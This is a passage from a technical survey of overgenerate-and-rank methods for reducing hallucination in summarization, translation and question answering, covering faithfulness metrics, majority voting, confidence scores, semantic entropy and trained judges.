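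Falke and colleagues' labels are still in use. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of frontier models, includes 400 test items based on them.

### Ten candidates and a combined score

Wan and colleagues got better results four years later, with several measures instead of one. They used BART, a summarization model with 406 million parameters, on two collections of news articles. Summaries in the CNN/DailyMail collection stay close to the article's wording. XSum's human-written summaries are single sentences that reword the article, and more than 70% of them contain hallucinations. A model trained on XSum therefore learns to add unsupported facts.

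They first compared ways of generating text. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold *p*, here 0.9. Beam search kept ten partial summaries at each step. In the table, the DAE error rate is the share of sentences with at least one grammatical relation that DAE classifies as unsupported. The other columns show how many of 200 summaries annotators rated free of factual errors.

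| Method | XSum, DAE errors | XSum, rated error-free | CNN/DailyMail, DAE errors | CNN/DailyMail, rated error-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 76.20% | 32.0% | 21.61% | 81.5% |
| Greedy decoding | 65.35% | 45.0% | 8.15% | 92.5% |
| Beam search | 63.49% | 43.5% | 3.30% | 98.0% |
| Beam search with ranking | 51.48% | 49.5% | 1.92% | 98.5% |
| Beam search with lookahead | 50.04% | 56.5% | 1.68% | 98.5% |

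Random sampling was the least faithful method on both collections. The exact XSum figure is doubtful because it hardly changes when *p* drops to 0.1, where nucleus sampling should almost match greedy decoding; perhaps the setting had no effect in those runs. But DAE errors also rose for PEGASUS, another summarization model, from 68.33% under greedy decoding to 76.23% under sampling. Sampling makes candidates more varied but worse on average.

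Larger beams contained summaries that were more faithful, but the model seldom ranked them first. When Wan and colleagues picked the best candidate by each faithfulness measure, its score rose steadily with beam size, while the score of the model's own first choice barely changed. On XSum, the first choice's DAE error rate was 64.62% with two beams and 63.49% with ten. Some of the rise in the best score is automatic, since the highest of ten noisy scores will usually exceed the highest of two.

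To find those better candidates, Wan and colleagues combined four measures:

- FactCC is a classifier trained on automatically generated examples of factual errors.
- DAE looks for unsupported grammatical relations.
- BS-Fact measures how closely each word in the summary matches some word in the article, using numerical representations of meaning.
- QuestEval is a question-answering check.

They fitted the weights by linear regression to human judgments of faithfulness. With each measure on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

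$$s = 0.29\,\text{FactCC} - 0.29\,\text{DAE} + 1.97\,\text{BS-Fact} + 0.94\,\text{QuestEval} - 1.91$$

BS-Fact has the largest weight, but its values differ so little between candidates that it doesn't dominate the combined score. On XSum, always choosing the candidate with the highest BS-Fact raises that measure by only 0.007 on average, which adds 0.014 to that score. Choosing by FactCC instead raises FactCC by 0.19, which adds 0.055. BS-Fact is also likely to miss the Prince George error, because all the words match.

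Combining measures helps because ranking by only one favors outputs that suit that measure's quirks. Ranking by FactCC alone nearly doubled the FactCC score on XSum, from 22.97 to 41.93, but left the DAE error rate at 63.47%. Ranking by DAE alone cut DAE errors to 50.82% but left FactCC at 23.27. Ranking by the combined score did almost as well on each measure as ranking by that measure alone, with 40.11 on FactCC and 51.48% on DAE. The combined score still correlated only loosely with a separate set of human judgments, at 0.37, compared with 0.30 for BS-Fact, the best single measure.

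The fall in DAE errors from 63.49% to 51.48% probably overstates the benefit, because DAE is part of the ranker. In human ratings, which are a fairer test, ranking raised the share of error-free XSum summaries from 43.5% to 49.5% and cut the share with major errors from 44.5% to 36.5%. The six-point gain in error-free summaries is only 12 summaries out of 200, so chance may account for some of it, and about half of the selected summaries still had errors. On CNN/DailyMail, 98.0% of beam search summaries were already error-free, so ranking had little room to improve them.

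Lookahead did better on XSum. It changes which summaries the model writes, while ranking can only choose among finished ones. At each step, the program has the model complete a summary from each of the five most probable next tokens and scores the results with BS-Fact. It then adds each score, multiplied by a weight, to the log-probability of the summary so far. In one example, "World" was the most probable next word but led to an unfaithful summary, while "British" led to a faithful one. Generating these completions took about four times as long as ranking. Wan and colleagues also trained a faster model to imitate both methods.

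Scoring the unfinished text directly would take less computation, but it hardly helped because the measures are designed for complete summaries. *PrefixNLI* (2025) instead uses an entailment model trained to check incomplete text. This improved the faithfulness of a three-billion-parameter model by 5.7 points on CNN/DailyMail and 6.2 on XSum. Generation took up to 2.9 times as long with a one-billion-parameter model, but only 1.4 times as long with an eight-billion-parameter one, because the checker stays the same size.

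### Faithfulness and copying

A summary copied word for word from the article can hardly contradict it, so a ranker could improve faithfulness just by picking the candidate that rewords the article least. Falke and colleagues' figures fit this concern, since the system with errors in only 8% of its summaries also reworded the articles least of the three.

Wan and colleagues measured abstractiveness on the 200 XSum articles from the human evaluation and found that the more faithful methods tended to copy more. Compared with plain beam search, lookahead increased the share of error-free summaries by a relative 29.89% (from 43.5% to 56.5%) and reduced abstractiveness by 7.27%. The ratio between these percentages means little because they come from different scales, though Wan and colleagues stress that the gain is four times the loss. Still, the small drop in abstractiveness suggests that copying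 doesn't fully explain the gain in faithfulness. When they added abstractiveness to the lookahead score, with a quarter of the weight, the summaries became more abstractive and slightly less faithful.

A faithful summary can also leave out what matters. Annotators chose the most and least informative of five summaries for each article, and Wan and colleagues scored each method by the percentage of times its summary was chosen as most informative minus the percentage of times it was chosen as least informative. On CNN/DailyMail, ranking lowered the score from 8.5 to −2.8, while lookahead raised it to 31.0. On XSum, ranking made almost no difference.

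The problem is more serious when a summary should contain only a few of the source's facts. *FactReranker* (2023) tested rankers on ten candidate summaries of radiology reports. Choosing the candidate whose medical facts best matched the full report performed worst, behind even ranking by the model's own probabilities. The full report and a good summary contain quite different facts.

### Repairing translations that look wrong

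In machine translation, researchers usually reserve the word hallucination for output that is detached from the source sentence, whereas a mistranslated name is an ordinary error. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) gives the example of a German sentence about moving into the rooms and opening the windows to the view, which was translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

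Such failures are rare, so generating ten translations of every sentence would mostly be wasted effort. Guerreiro and colleagues generate more only when the first attempt looks suspicious:

1. The model translates the sentence as usual, and the program computes its confidence, which is the average log-probability of the tokens it chose.
2. If the confidence is very low, the model produces ten alternatives with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each run.
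3. COMET-QE, a quality-estimation model, reads the source and each alternative and gives each a quality score. The system outputs the one with the highest score.

The confidence check adds almost no computation, because the model computes these probabilities anyway. Low confidence is a useful warning of hallucination in other tasks too. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, generated sentences from tables and found that 99.0% of those with the lowest uncertainty were faithful, but only 41.3% of those with the highest.

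Guerreiro and colleagues tried the method on 200 flagged translations from German into English. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the share of hallucinations fell by two-thirds. Almost all the already correct translations stayed correct. Part of the gain probably comes from trying again, since Guerreiro and colleagues attribute most hallucinations to "bad luck" in generation. Translations with no connection to the source were the hardest to repair.

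COMET-QE ranked candidates well, which was surprising because it is poor at detecting hallucinations. When the researchers used it to filter translations flagged for low confidence, it missed nearly 80% of the hallucinations. Quality-estimation models are trained on few terrible translations, so they can't distinguish a hallucination from a lesser error. Choosing among ten candidates is probably easier because the model only has to recognize a good one.

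*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) compares COMET-QE with other rankers, using the same translation model. One ranker uses LaBSE, which turns sentences in different languages into vectors, and measures how similar the source and translation vectors are. Another, ALTI, needs no second model. It estimates how much the source, rather than the words already written, contributed to each output word.

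Three annotators labelled the results for 200 sentences, which the researchers had chosen so that about half of the original translations were hallucinations.

| Ranker | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| None (original translation) | 20% | 53% |
| ALTI | 49% | 22% |
| COMET-QE | 54% | 22% |
| LaBSE | 56% | 16% |

LaBSE's lead over COMET-QE was statistically significant for hallucinations but not for correct translations. LaBSE fails to detect most ordinary errors, presumably because one wrong word barely changes the overall meaning, and COMET-QE is better at avoiding those. ALTI detects the worst failures but can't rank fairly good translations. Dale and colleagues also tested for entailment in both directions between source and translation. This detects omissions, because a shortened translation doesn't entail the full source. But the scores cluster near 0 and 1, so they are a poor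 guide to how serious an error is.

Dropout combined with beam search gave better candidates than sampling did, and quality was still improving beyond ten candidates.

The approach also works on a large language model. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) tested ALMA-7B-R, which hallucinated in 0.01% to 0.46% of sentences, depending on the target language. The best repair method they tried was generating 40 candidates and choosing one with LaBSE. It fixed 8,349 of 8,470 hallucinations in Chinese and 3,598 of 3,682 in Icelandic. These rates of about 98% are probably too high, because the fixes were judged by an automatic detector that measures similarity of meaning across languages, much as LaBSE does.

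### Rankers for current language models

Researchers now often use a language model as the judge, which receives the source, a candidate and instructions, and returns a label or a score. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), for example, the judge sees a document and one summary sentence, and returns 1 if the document directly supports every claim in the sentence and 0 otherwise. A ranker needs finer scores, because several candidates may all get a 1. One solution is to average the labels over all of a candidate's sentences, though this can hide an invented claim, as Falke and colleagues' formula can.

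Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) reviewed research on summaries, question answering and translation in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*. They found that language-model judges usually agree with people better than other measures do. This isn't true of every model or prompt. In *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025), an entailment model scored 0.88 at spotting hallucinated translations from French into English. Llama 3 8B averaged 0.61, with scores ranging from 0.53 to 0.73 depending on the prompt.

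Judges also make many mistakes on answers based on supplied data or retrieved passages. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini-high as a judge of texts written from structured data. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful texts, was 75.1% with an ordinary prompt and 85.1% when the prompt included other models' responses from the dataset with human labels marking their errors. A live system rarely has such labels for a new input, so the lower figure is a better guide to how well that judge would rank outputs. Newer judges are probably more accurate.

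Even a summary with a high faithfulness score can contain hallucinations. In *TrueBrief* (2026), a judge's scores averaged 0.97 for 651 summaries without hallucinations and 0.81 for 185 with them. But a quarter of the summaries with hallucinations scored 0.88 or more, and at least one had a perfect score.

These experiments test judges on separate outputs, not on candidates for the same input. In *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation*, Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues (2025) ranked up to 32 translations of each document, between English and Japanese, using trained quality-estimation models and the language model Gemma 3. They measured general quality, not hallucination. With 32 candidates, ranking with the best trained model raised scores on BLEURT, an automatic measure of quality, by 5.09 points. Gemma raised them by 4.30 when it scored each translation out of 100. For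 the longest documents the gains fell to 2.34 and 1.40, partly because many of the trained models, and BLEURT, can process only 512 tokens.

Asking Gemma to list errors and add up penalties worked much worse. Gemma may list a single major error for a nonsensical translation but more errors for a flawed but understandable one, which then gets the lower score. For one translation model, ranking 32 candidates this way reduced the score on COMET-22, another automatic measure, from 72.62 without ranking to 71.30. Adding a category of critical errors with a very large penalty helped only a little.

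In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 candidate summaries from Llama 3 and three older models. Their rankers, FENICE and FIZZ, split a summary into short factual claims and check each against the article. When FENICE chose among Llama 3's XSum summaries, the average FIZZ score rose from 22.11 to 27.38. The candidates with the highest FIZZ scores averaged 50.80. However, entailment measured against human-written summaries instead of the article hardly changed.

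Soetedjo and colleagues argue that comparing candidates with the source alone is not enough, so they add a score for how well the candidates agree with each other. In a human evaluation of an older model's summaries of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles, the best combination of scores raised factuality from 4.79 out of 5 without ranking to 4.87. Two other versions did slightly worse than no ranking, at 4.74 and 4.77. As in Wan and colleagues' test on the same collection, the unranked summaries were already accurate enough to leave little room for improvement.

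When a model answers from retrieved passages, a ranker can also choose the citations. *SelfCite* (2025) samples several possible citations for each statement $r$ in an answer. For a set of cited sentences $E$ from the retrieved text $C$, the score is

$$\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The first term is high if the model would probably write the statement after reading only the cited sentences. The second is low if the statement becomes improbable when those sentences are removed. The best citation therefore contains all the evidence the statement needs. But the statement never changes, so if the passages don't support it, the system can only choose the least bad citation for a hallucination.

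## Ranking without a source: agreement, confidence and trained judges

If a user asks when a library opened and supplies no document, a ranker has to rely on indirect evidence. It can check whether the candidates agree with each other, compare the model's confidence in each one, or pass them to another model trained to recognize errors.

### Majority voting

Suppose a model answers the library question five times:

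1. 1911
2. It opened in 1911.
3. 1908
4. The library opened its doors in 1911.
5. 1923

A program that extracts the years finds three votes for 1911 and one each for 1908 and 1923, so it outputs 1911. Wang and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 under the name self-consistency. They used it on reasoning problems, where the model writes out its working before each answer. The vote ignores the working and counts only the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$:

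$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if candidate $i$ gave the answer $a$, and 0 otherwise.

Voting suits reasoning problems because many lines of working can lead to the same answer. Greedy decoding follows only one of them, and a single slip can ruin it. A vote over many samples approximates the answer with the highest total probability, summed over every line of working $z$ that reaches it:

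$$\arg\max_a \sum_z P(z, a \mid x)$$

Voting can raise accuracy substantially. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with one attempt and 74.4% with a vote over 40 attempts.

### Why wrong answers have to scatter

The right answer can win a vote without a majority, as long as the wrong answers are spread out. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and seven wrong answers have a probability of 10% each. In 40 samples, the right answer will get about 12 votes and each wrong one about four. But if a single wrong answer has a probability of 40%, it will usually win, and extra samples make this more likely. With only two possible answers and a 40% chance of the right one, a single sample is right 40% of the time, a majority vote over five samples 32%, and a vote over 25 samples 15%.

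In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give a real example of errors that concentrate on one wrong answer. They asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. In a vote over five samples, "BMW" would win an outright majority about 91% of the time.

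*The Hitchhiker's Guide* states that accuracy rises steadily with N and levels off after about 40 samples, but this can't hold for every problem. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares voting over 64 samples with taking a single sample on hard science problems. For small models, voting lowered the expected accuracy on most of the problems. The overall score didn't necessarily fall, because a problem that the model gets right 10% of the time can lose at most 10 percentage points, whereas one it gets right 60% of the time can gain up to 40.

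It would help to know in advance which problems to vote on. The study tried two signals that need only a few samples, the share of votes for the leading answer and the model's uncertainty about each token, but neither worked. Bigger models may not solve this either, since *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors repeated across samples stay as common or become more common as models grow.

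### Agreement in free text

Counting votes requires answers that a program can match exactly. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement by putting all the candidates into one prompt and asking the language model to select the most consistent one. This works even if no two candidates match. In one example, each candidate is a different list of names, and the model picks the list whose names occur most often in the others.

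Chen and colleagues used eight candidates per input. For the database queries in the table, the ordinary vote runs each candidate program and groups them by result, while the universal version uses only the code. The last two rows show the share of answers that a fine-tuned GPT-3 model judged truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 open-ended questions.

| Task and model | Greedy | Random candidate | Ordinary vote | Universal self-consistency |
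|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, PaLM 2-L | 85.7% | 82.9% | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| MATH (competition problems), PaLM 2-L | 30.8% | 28.0% | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| Database queries, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42.4% | 41.9% | 45.6% | 45.5% |
| TruthfulQA, PaLM 2-L | 62.1% | 62.9% | n/a | 67.7% |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.8% | 80.6% | n/a | 82.5% |

The universal version performs almost as well as the ordinary vote where both are possible, and it also helps on TruthfulQA. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain over greedy decoding is only about 22 questions out of 817, which is weak evidence because the GPT-3 judge is wrong on 5 to 10% of answers. The gain for PaLM 2-L is twice as large.

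Changing the order of the candidates in the prompt made little difference. Truthfulness kept improving with more candidates, but accuracy on GSM8K fell at 16. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because models count imperfectly and handle long prompts less well. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) reports that a model given this kind of prompt compared mathematics answers step by step, but chose immediately when the answers were code. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, say that universal self-consistency loses accuracy on short answers. In their method, the model produces a few extra tokens that summarize each candidate, and the candidate whose summary is most like the others is selected. This method did better on average on both short and long answers,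 and added at most 0.9% to the running time.

Chen and colleagues argue that a model can judge which candidate is most consistent more easily than which is correct, and they found that the model's choice matched the majority vote more often than it was right. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) supports them. When models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters picked the best of their own candidates, they scored 8 to 17 points below a majority vote over the same candidates in all four settings. The analysis code had at first scored the majority answer instead of the model's pick, an error the researchers noticed only because the two sets of results agreed to the decimal place.

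### Voting on single claims

A long answer can contain both true and false claims, so choosing one whole candidate means accepting its errors. An alternative is to vote on each claim separately. Suppose a model writes five biographies of an architect. All five say she was born in Leeds, four say she studied in Paris, and one says she won a prize in 1987. A rule that keeps any claim found in at least three biographies would drop the prize.

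*Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) describes how to automate this:

1. Split each candidate into small factual claims. Using a language model for this would be expensive with many candidates, so the program treats each sentence as one claim.
2. Group the claims that make the same point.
3. Keep the groups that recur in enough candidates.
4. Merge what is left into one answer.

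Strictly speaking, this isn't overgenerate-and-rank, because the final text may differ from every candidate. It can combine true claims that no single candidate contained together, but the merging step can also introduce errors. The vote also penalizes facts the model rarely recalls. If the architect really did win the prize, the model recalled it in only one of five attempts, and the program can't distinguish that from an invention.

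*Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich et al., 2025) arranges the sampled responses in a graph that shows where they share content and where they diverge, then builds the final response from it. On two biography-writing tasks, this raised factual precision, the share of claims that are true, by up to 31% over an average sampled response. It also needed over 80% fewer calls to a language-model judge than other methods. An average sample is an easy baseline, though, since greedy decoding often beats it.

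*Integrative Decoding* (2024) uses agreement among sampled responses while generating a new one. It attaches each sampled response to its own copy of the prompt. The model processes all the copies in parallel, and the program combines their predictions to choose each next token, so a token needs support across many of the sampled responses.

### Confidence as a score

The model's own token probabilities are the evidence that takes the least computation to obtain. Multiplying them penalizes long answers. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and thirty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.21, even though every token in the longer answer has a higher probability. Rankers therefore often use the average log-probability per token, as Guerreiro and colleagues' confidence check did.

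Both versions measure confidence in wording as well as in facts. If a model puts nearly all its probability on the library having opened in 1911 but spreads it over twenty ways of phrasing this, each phrasing has a low probability.

An entailment model can correct for this by comparing meanings. For a candidate $y_i$, the agreement score adds up the probabilities that it and each candidate support each other:

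$$\text{AS}(y_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{Entailment}(y_i, y_j)$$

With a perfect entailment model, the three library answers that give 1911 would each score 3, counting an answer's match with itself, and the other two would each score 1. The score is a majority vote that also works on free text.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023), a different team from the Wan and colleagues who ranked news summaries, tested both scores as rankers in *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*. In their task, the model receives a conversation and a text containing relevant knowledge, and its reply should stick to that text. The generator reads the text but the rankers don't, so the experiment shows how far ranking by confidence or agreement alone can reduce hallucination.

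They fine-tuned four models on the training set of FaithDial, a dialogue dataset, and tested them on FaithDial and two other datasets. The table shows the percentage of faithful replies from the smallest model, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, when each reply was chosen from five candidates.

| Generation | Ranking | FaithDial | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | none | 66.0 | 43.2 | 12.1 |
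| Beam search | average log-probability | 73.9 | 42.9 | 11.6 |
| Beam search | agreement score | 71.6 | 44.8 | 13.2 |
| Nucleus sampling | none | 91.2 | 38.3 | 14.6 |
| Nucleus sampling | average log-probability | 97.6 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Nucleus sampling | agreement score | 95.7 | 40.8 | 15.1 |

Ranking sampled replies by log-probability cut the share of unfaithful FaithDial replies from 8.8% to 2.4%. The larger models showed a similar pattern, with a few exceptions. On TopicalChat, the same method lowered T5-base's share of faithful replies from 26.4% to 23.8%. Most replies on that dataset stayed unfaithful with every ranker, probably because the models had never been trained on it.

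Ranking by agreement improved the most with more candidates. With beam search on FaithDial, increasing the candidates from five to 20 raised the share of selected responses that were faithful from 71.6% to 78.1%, while ranking by log-probability dropped from 73.9% to 72.9%. This is probably because each new candidate adds evidence about the earlier ones, but doesn't change their log-probabilities.

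A separate classifier that neither ranker used graded the replies, so these results avoid the circularity in some of the dialogue experiments described earlier. But Wan, Wu and colleagues report only faithfulness, and the chosen replies may have copied more or said less. For individual replies, both scores also correlated only weakly with hallucination. Across the four models, the correlations ranged from −0.17 to −0.27 for log-probability and from −0.07 to −0.17 for the agreement score.

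Confidence is probably more informative here than on an open question. The model's input contains the facts, so a reply that follows them tends to have a high probability. Without a source, a high probability may only mean that the answer was common in the training data, as with "BMW" above.

Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, ranked candidates by how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, instead of using only the probability of the token it picked. This modestly beat ranking by log-probability in all 12 combinations of three models and four tests of mathematics, code and science. They also measured how many of the network's layers each prediction took to settle. In one set of mathematics problems, 41% of the candidates that settled latest were correct, compared with 17% of those that settled earliest.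 However, this measure scored about 0.6 at telling right candidates from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A simpler option is to show the model an answer, ask if it is correct, and use the probability of the word "True" as the answer's score. In all the settings Gekhman and colleagues tested, this score ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than the probability of the answer itself did. For the Volvo question, they had two right and four wrong answers, or eight right–wrong pairs. The answer's probability ordered three of the pairs correctly, and the probability of "True" ordered five.

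### Semantic entropy detects but does not rank

Farquhar and colleagues published a well-known method for detecting hallucinations in 2024, based on semantic entropy. Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, explain how to compute it. The program samples several answers and groups those that entail each other in both directions. Both directions matter because "Paris" implies "a city in France" but not the reverse. If $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

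$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c) \log p(c)$$

The library answers form three groups with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so $H$ is about 0.95. It would be 0 if all five agreed and 1.61 if all five differed.

This entropy describes the question as a whole, so all five candidates share the value 0.95 and a ranker can't use it to choose among them. It can help a system decide whether to answer at all. A ranker alone can't make that decision, because it always picks a winner, even if the five candidates give five different years. A system can combine the two by ranking the candidates and refusing to answer when the entropy is too high.

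A model can have high entropy even when it knows the subject. Park and Cho give the example of asking for one way to measure the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding. A model that knows several valid methods may name a different one each time. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a model that says "1911" every time may be wrong every time. Estimating entropy also takes many samples, a lot of which repeat each other. Park and Cho reduce this waste by penalizing tokens that would make a new answer too similar in meaning to earlier ones, and then correct the estimate for the effect of the penalty.

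### Trained judges

Instead of relying on the generator's own behaviour, developers can train a separate model to score answers. A common type is the reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the model learns a score $r$ that predicts their preferences:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If a reward model scores one answer 2 points above another, it predicts an 88% chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. But people value clarity and a confident tone as well as accuracy, and they may not notice a false date, so a high score is only weak evidence that an answer is true.

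Where answers can be checked, as in mathematics, developers can train a judge on correctness instead. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier this way, and it gives each solution a single score. Process reward models score every step, which shows where a solution went wrong, but someone has to define what counts as a step.

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that score every token. The paper uses "hallucination" mainly to mean errors in reasoning, such as a faulty calculation, rather than false statements about the world. To make training data, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write two solutions to each of a large set of mathematics problems. Four other models marked suspected errors, and the researchers combined the marks, giving more weight to the more reliable models. They then fine-tuned small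 Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to predict the probability that each token belongs to an error. These detectors are fast because they process each solution once and generate no text.

The largest detector had an F1 score of 0.65 for finding the wrong tokens in faulty solutions to Math-500, a standard test, and the smallest scored 0.64. GPT-4.1 scored 0.47 and o4-mini 0.71. Both had helped label the detectors' training data.

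Min and colleagues then used the largest detector to rank candidate answers. They took only Math-500 problems that GPT-4o mini had first answered wrongly, generated ten new candidates for each, and tried three ways of combining each candidate's token scores into a single score.

| How the system chose among ten candidates | Correct |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 25.8% |
| Lowest average error probability over all tokens | 31.8% |
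| Lowest average over the 10% most suspicious tokens | 34.3% |
| Lowest minimum error probability | 35.2% |
| Perfect ranker | 56.4% |

The average over all tokens probably does worst of the three because, like Falke and colleagues' summary score, it can hide a single error. The 10% rule avoids this by focusing on the worst passages.

As Min and colleagues describe the winning rule, it ranks highest the candidate whose *least* suspicious token has the lowest error probability. It is hard to see why this would work so well, because almost every long solution has some token that is obviously fine. Perhaps the program took the minimum over probabilities of being correct, which would rank each candidate by its worst token. That would fit better with the success of the 10% rule.

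Choosing only problems with a wrong first answer also puts majority voting at a disadvantage, because the model's most common answer to these problems is more likely to be wrong than usual. And since no problem started with a right answer, the experiment can't measure how often the ranker would replace a right answer with a wrong one. For both reasons, the best rule's 9.4-point lead over the vote may be smaller on ordinary problems. Even the best rule found a correct candidate for only 62% of the problems that had one.

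A judge's skill also depends on its training data. The same detector, trained only on mathematics, had an F1 score of 0.49 on faulty programs by GPT-4o mini and 0.22 on those by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding code from both models to the training data raised the scores to 0.74 and 0.68. A developer who wants to catch false dates or names would need a judge trained on them.

### Do the gains carry over to factual recall?

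Most of the large gains from choosing among candidates have come in mathematics and code. The gains have so far been much smaller on questions that depend on recalling a fact.

Gekhman and colleagues ran an extreme version of the test. They used about 1,700 questions, which asked who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label a musician records for, or who wrote a book. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One of the rankers was a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. The table shows averages over the three models.

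| How the system chose the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding (one answer) | 21.2% |
| Random choice among 1,000 samples | 13.3% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
| Highest sequence probability | 22.3% |
| Trained probe | 23.7% |
| Perfect ranker | 44.3% |

A vote over 1,000 samples beat greedy decoding by only 0.8 points, whereas a vote over eight had gained 4.7 points on GSM8K. Agreement is still evidence of truth, because the vote did far better than a random choice. But when an answer is a few words long and requires no intermediate reasoning, the most common sample is usually the one greedy decoding would have produced.

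The perfect ranker's 44.3% overstates the remaining potential. A model that generates hundreds of record labels will sometimes produce the right one by chance, and a ranker could identify it only with information the model lacks. Failure to generate the right answer also limits accuracy. When the researchers added the right answer to the candidates wherever the model hadn't sampled it, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%.

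Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested five newer models that reason before answering. They took votes over 1, 5, 10 and 15 samples on 800 questions from SimpleQA and 600 from FACTS Parametric, two tests of factual knowledge. Accuracy hardly changed for most of the models, and o3-mini's stayed the same with 15 times as much computation. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, gaining about four points on SimpleQA.

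Hallucinations did become rarer. Wrong answers, which Zhao and colleagues count as a share of all questions, fell by about eight percentage points for GPT-5 mini, about five for o3-mini and over 15 for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Most of the improvement came from declining to answer. For the questions where a single sample gave a wrong answer and the vote over 15 samples did not, the table shows how often the vote found the right answer. In the remaining cases, the vote led to no answer.

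| Model | SimpleQA | FACTS Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 26.1% | 14.5% |
| o3-mini | 20.4% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.9% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14-billion version | 7.4% | 1.4% |

The likely reason is that wrong answers split the vote while refusals don't. If five samples give 1911, 1908, 1923 and "I don't know" twice, the refusal wins. Scattered errors still help, but only by showing that the model doesn't know the answer. This is useful to a developer who wants fewer false statements, though the user still doesn't get an answer.

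Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. A procedure that only samples from a fixed model and processes the results can't contain more information about the right answer than the model does. If a question has $m$ equally likely answers and the model holds $I$ units of information about which is right, then

$$P(\text{wrong or no answer}) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{I + \log 2}{\log m}$$

For a birthday that never appeared in the training data, $I$ is zero and $m$ is 365, so any such procedure must fail at least 88% of the time, however many samples it takes. Pure guessing fails 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose. The bound applies to majority voting, universal self-consistency and ranking by the model's own confidence, but not to a judge that knows things the generator doesn't or a ranker that can look up documents.

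The theorem allows for gains when the model has the information but fails to use it. This may have been true of Gemini 2.5 Flash on FACTS Parametric, whose questions resemble web searches. TruthfulQA may be similar, since its answers are sentences about widely discussed subjects, and universal self-consistency kept improving there as candidates were added. Zhao and colleagues tested only short answers, so their results may not extend to long ones. Ghosh and colleagues' results on biographies suggest that voting can remove false claims from long answers, but they compared voting with an average response, which doesn't show how the error rate changes as N grows.

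To test the role of information directly, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini more time to reason, rather than more candidates, on 200 questions about obscure facts. Without a search tool, accuracy didn't change and wrong answers rose by over ten percentage points. With a search tool, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% and wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%.

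## What more candidates can and cannot fix

A larger N helps only if some candidates are right and the ranker can find them, because extra candidates from the same model, unlike results from a search tool, supply no new information.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of inputs for which at least one of the N candidates is correct. If each candidate for an input is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all N are wrong with probability $(1-p)^N$. Coverage is therefore

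$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.2$, coverage is 20% for one candidate, 67% for five, 89% for ten and 99% for 20. The number of candidates needed for 99% coverage rises steeply as $p$ falls, from ten at $p = 0.37$ to 90 at $p = 0.05$ and 459 at $p = 0.01$.

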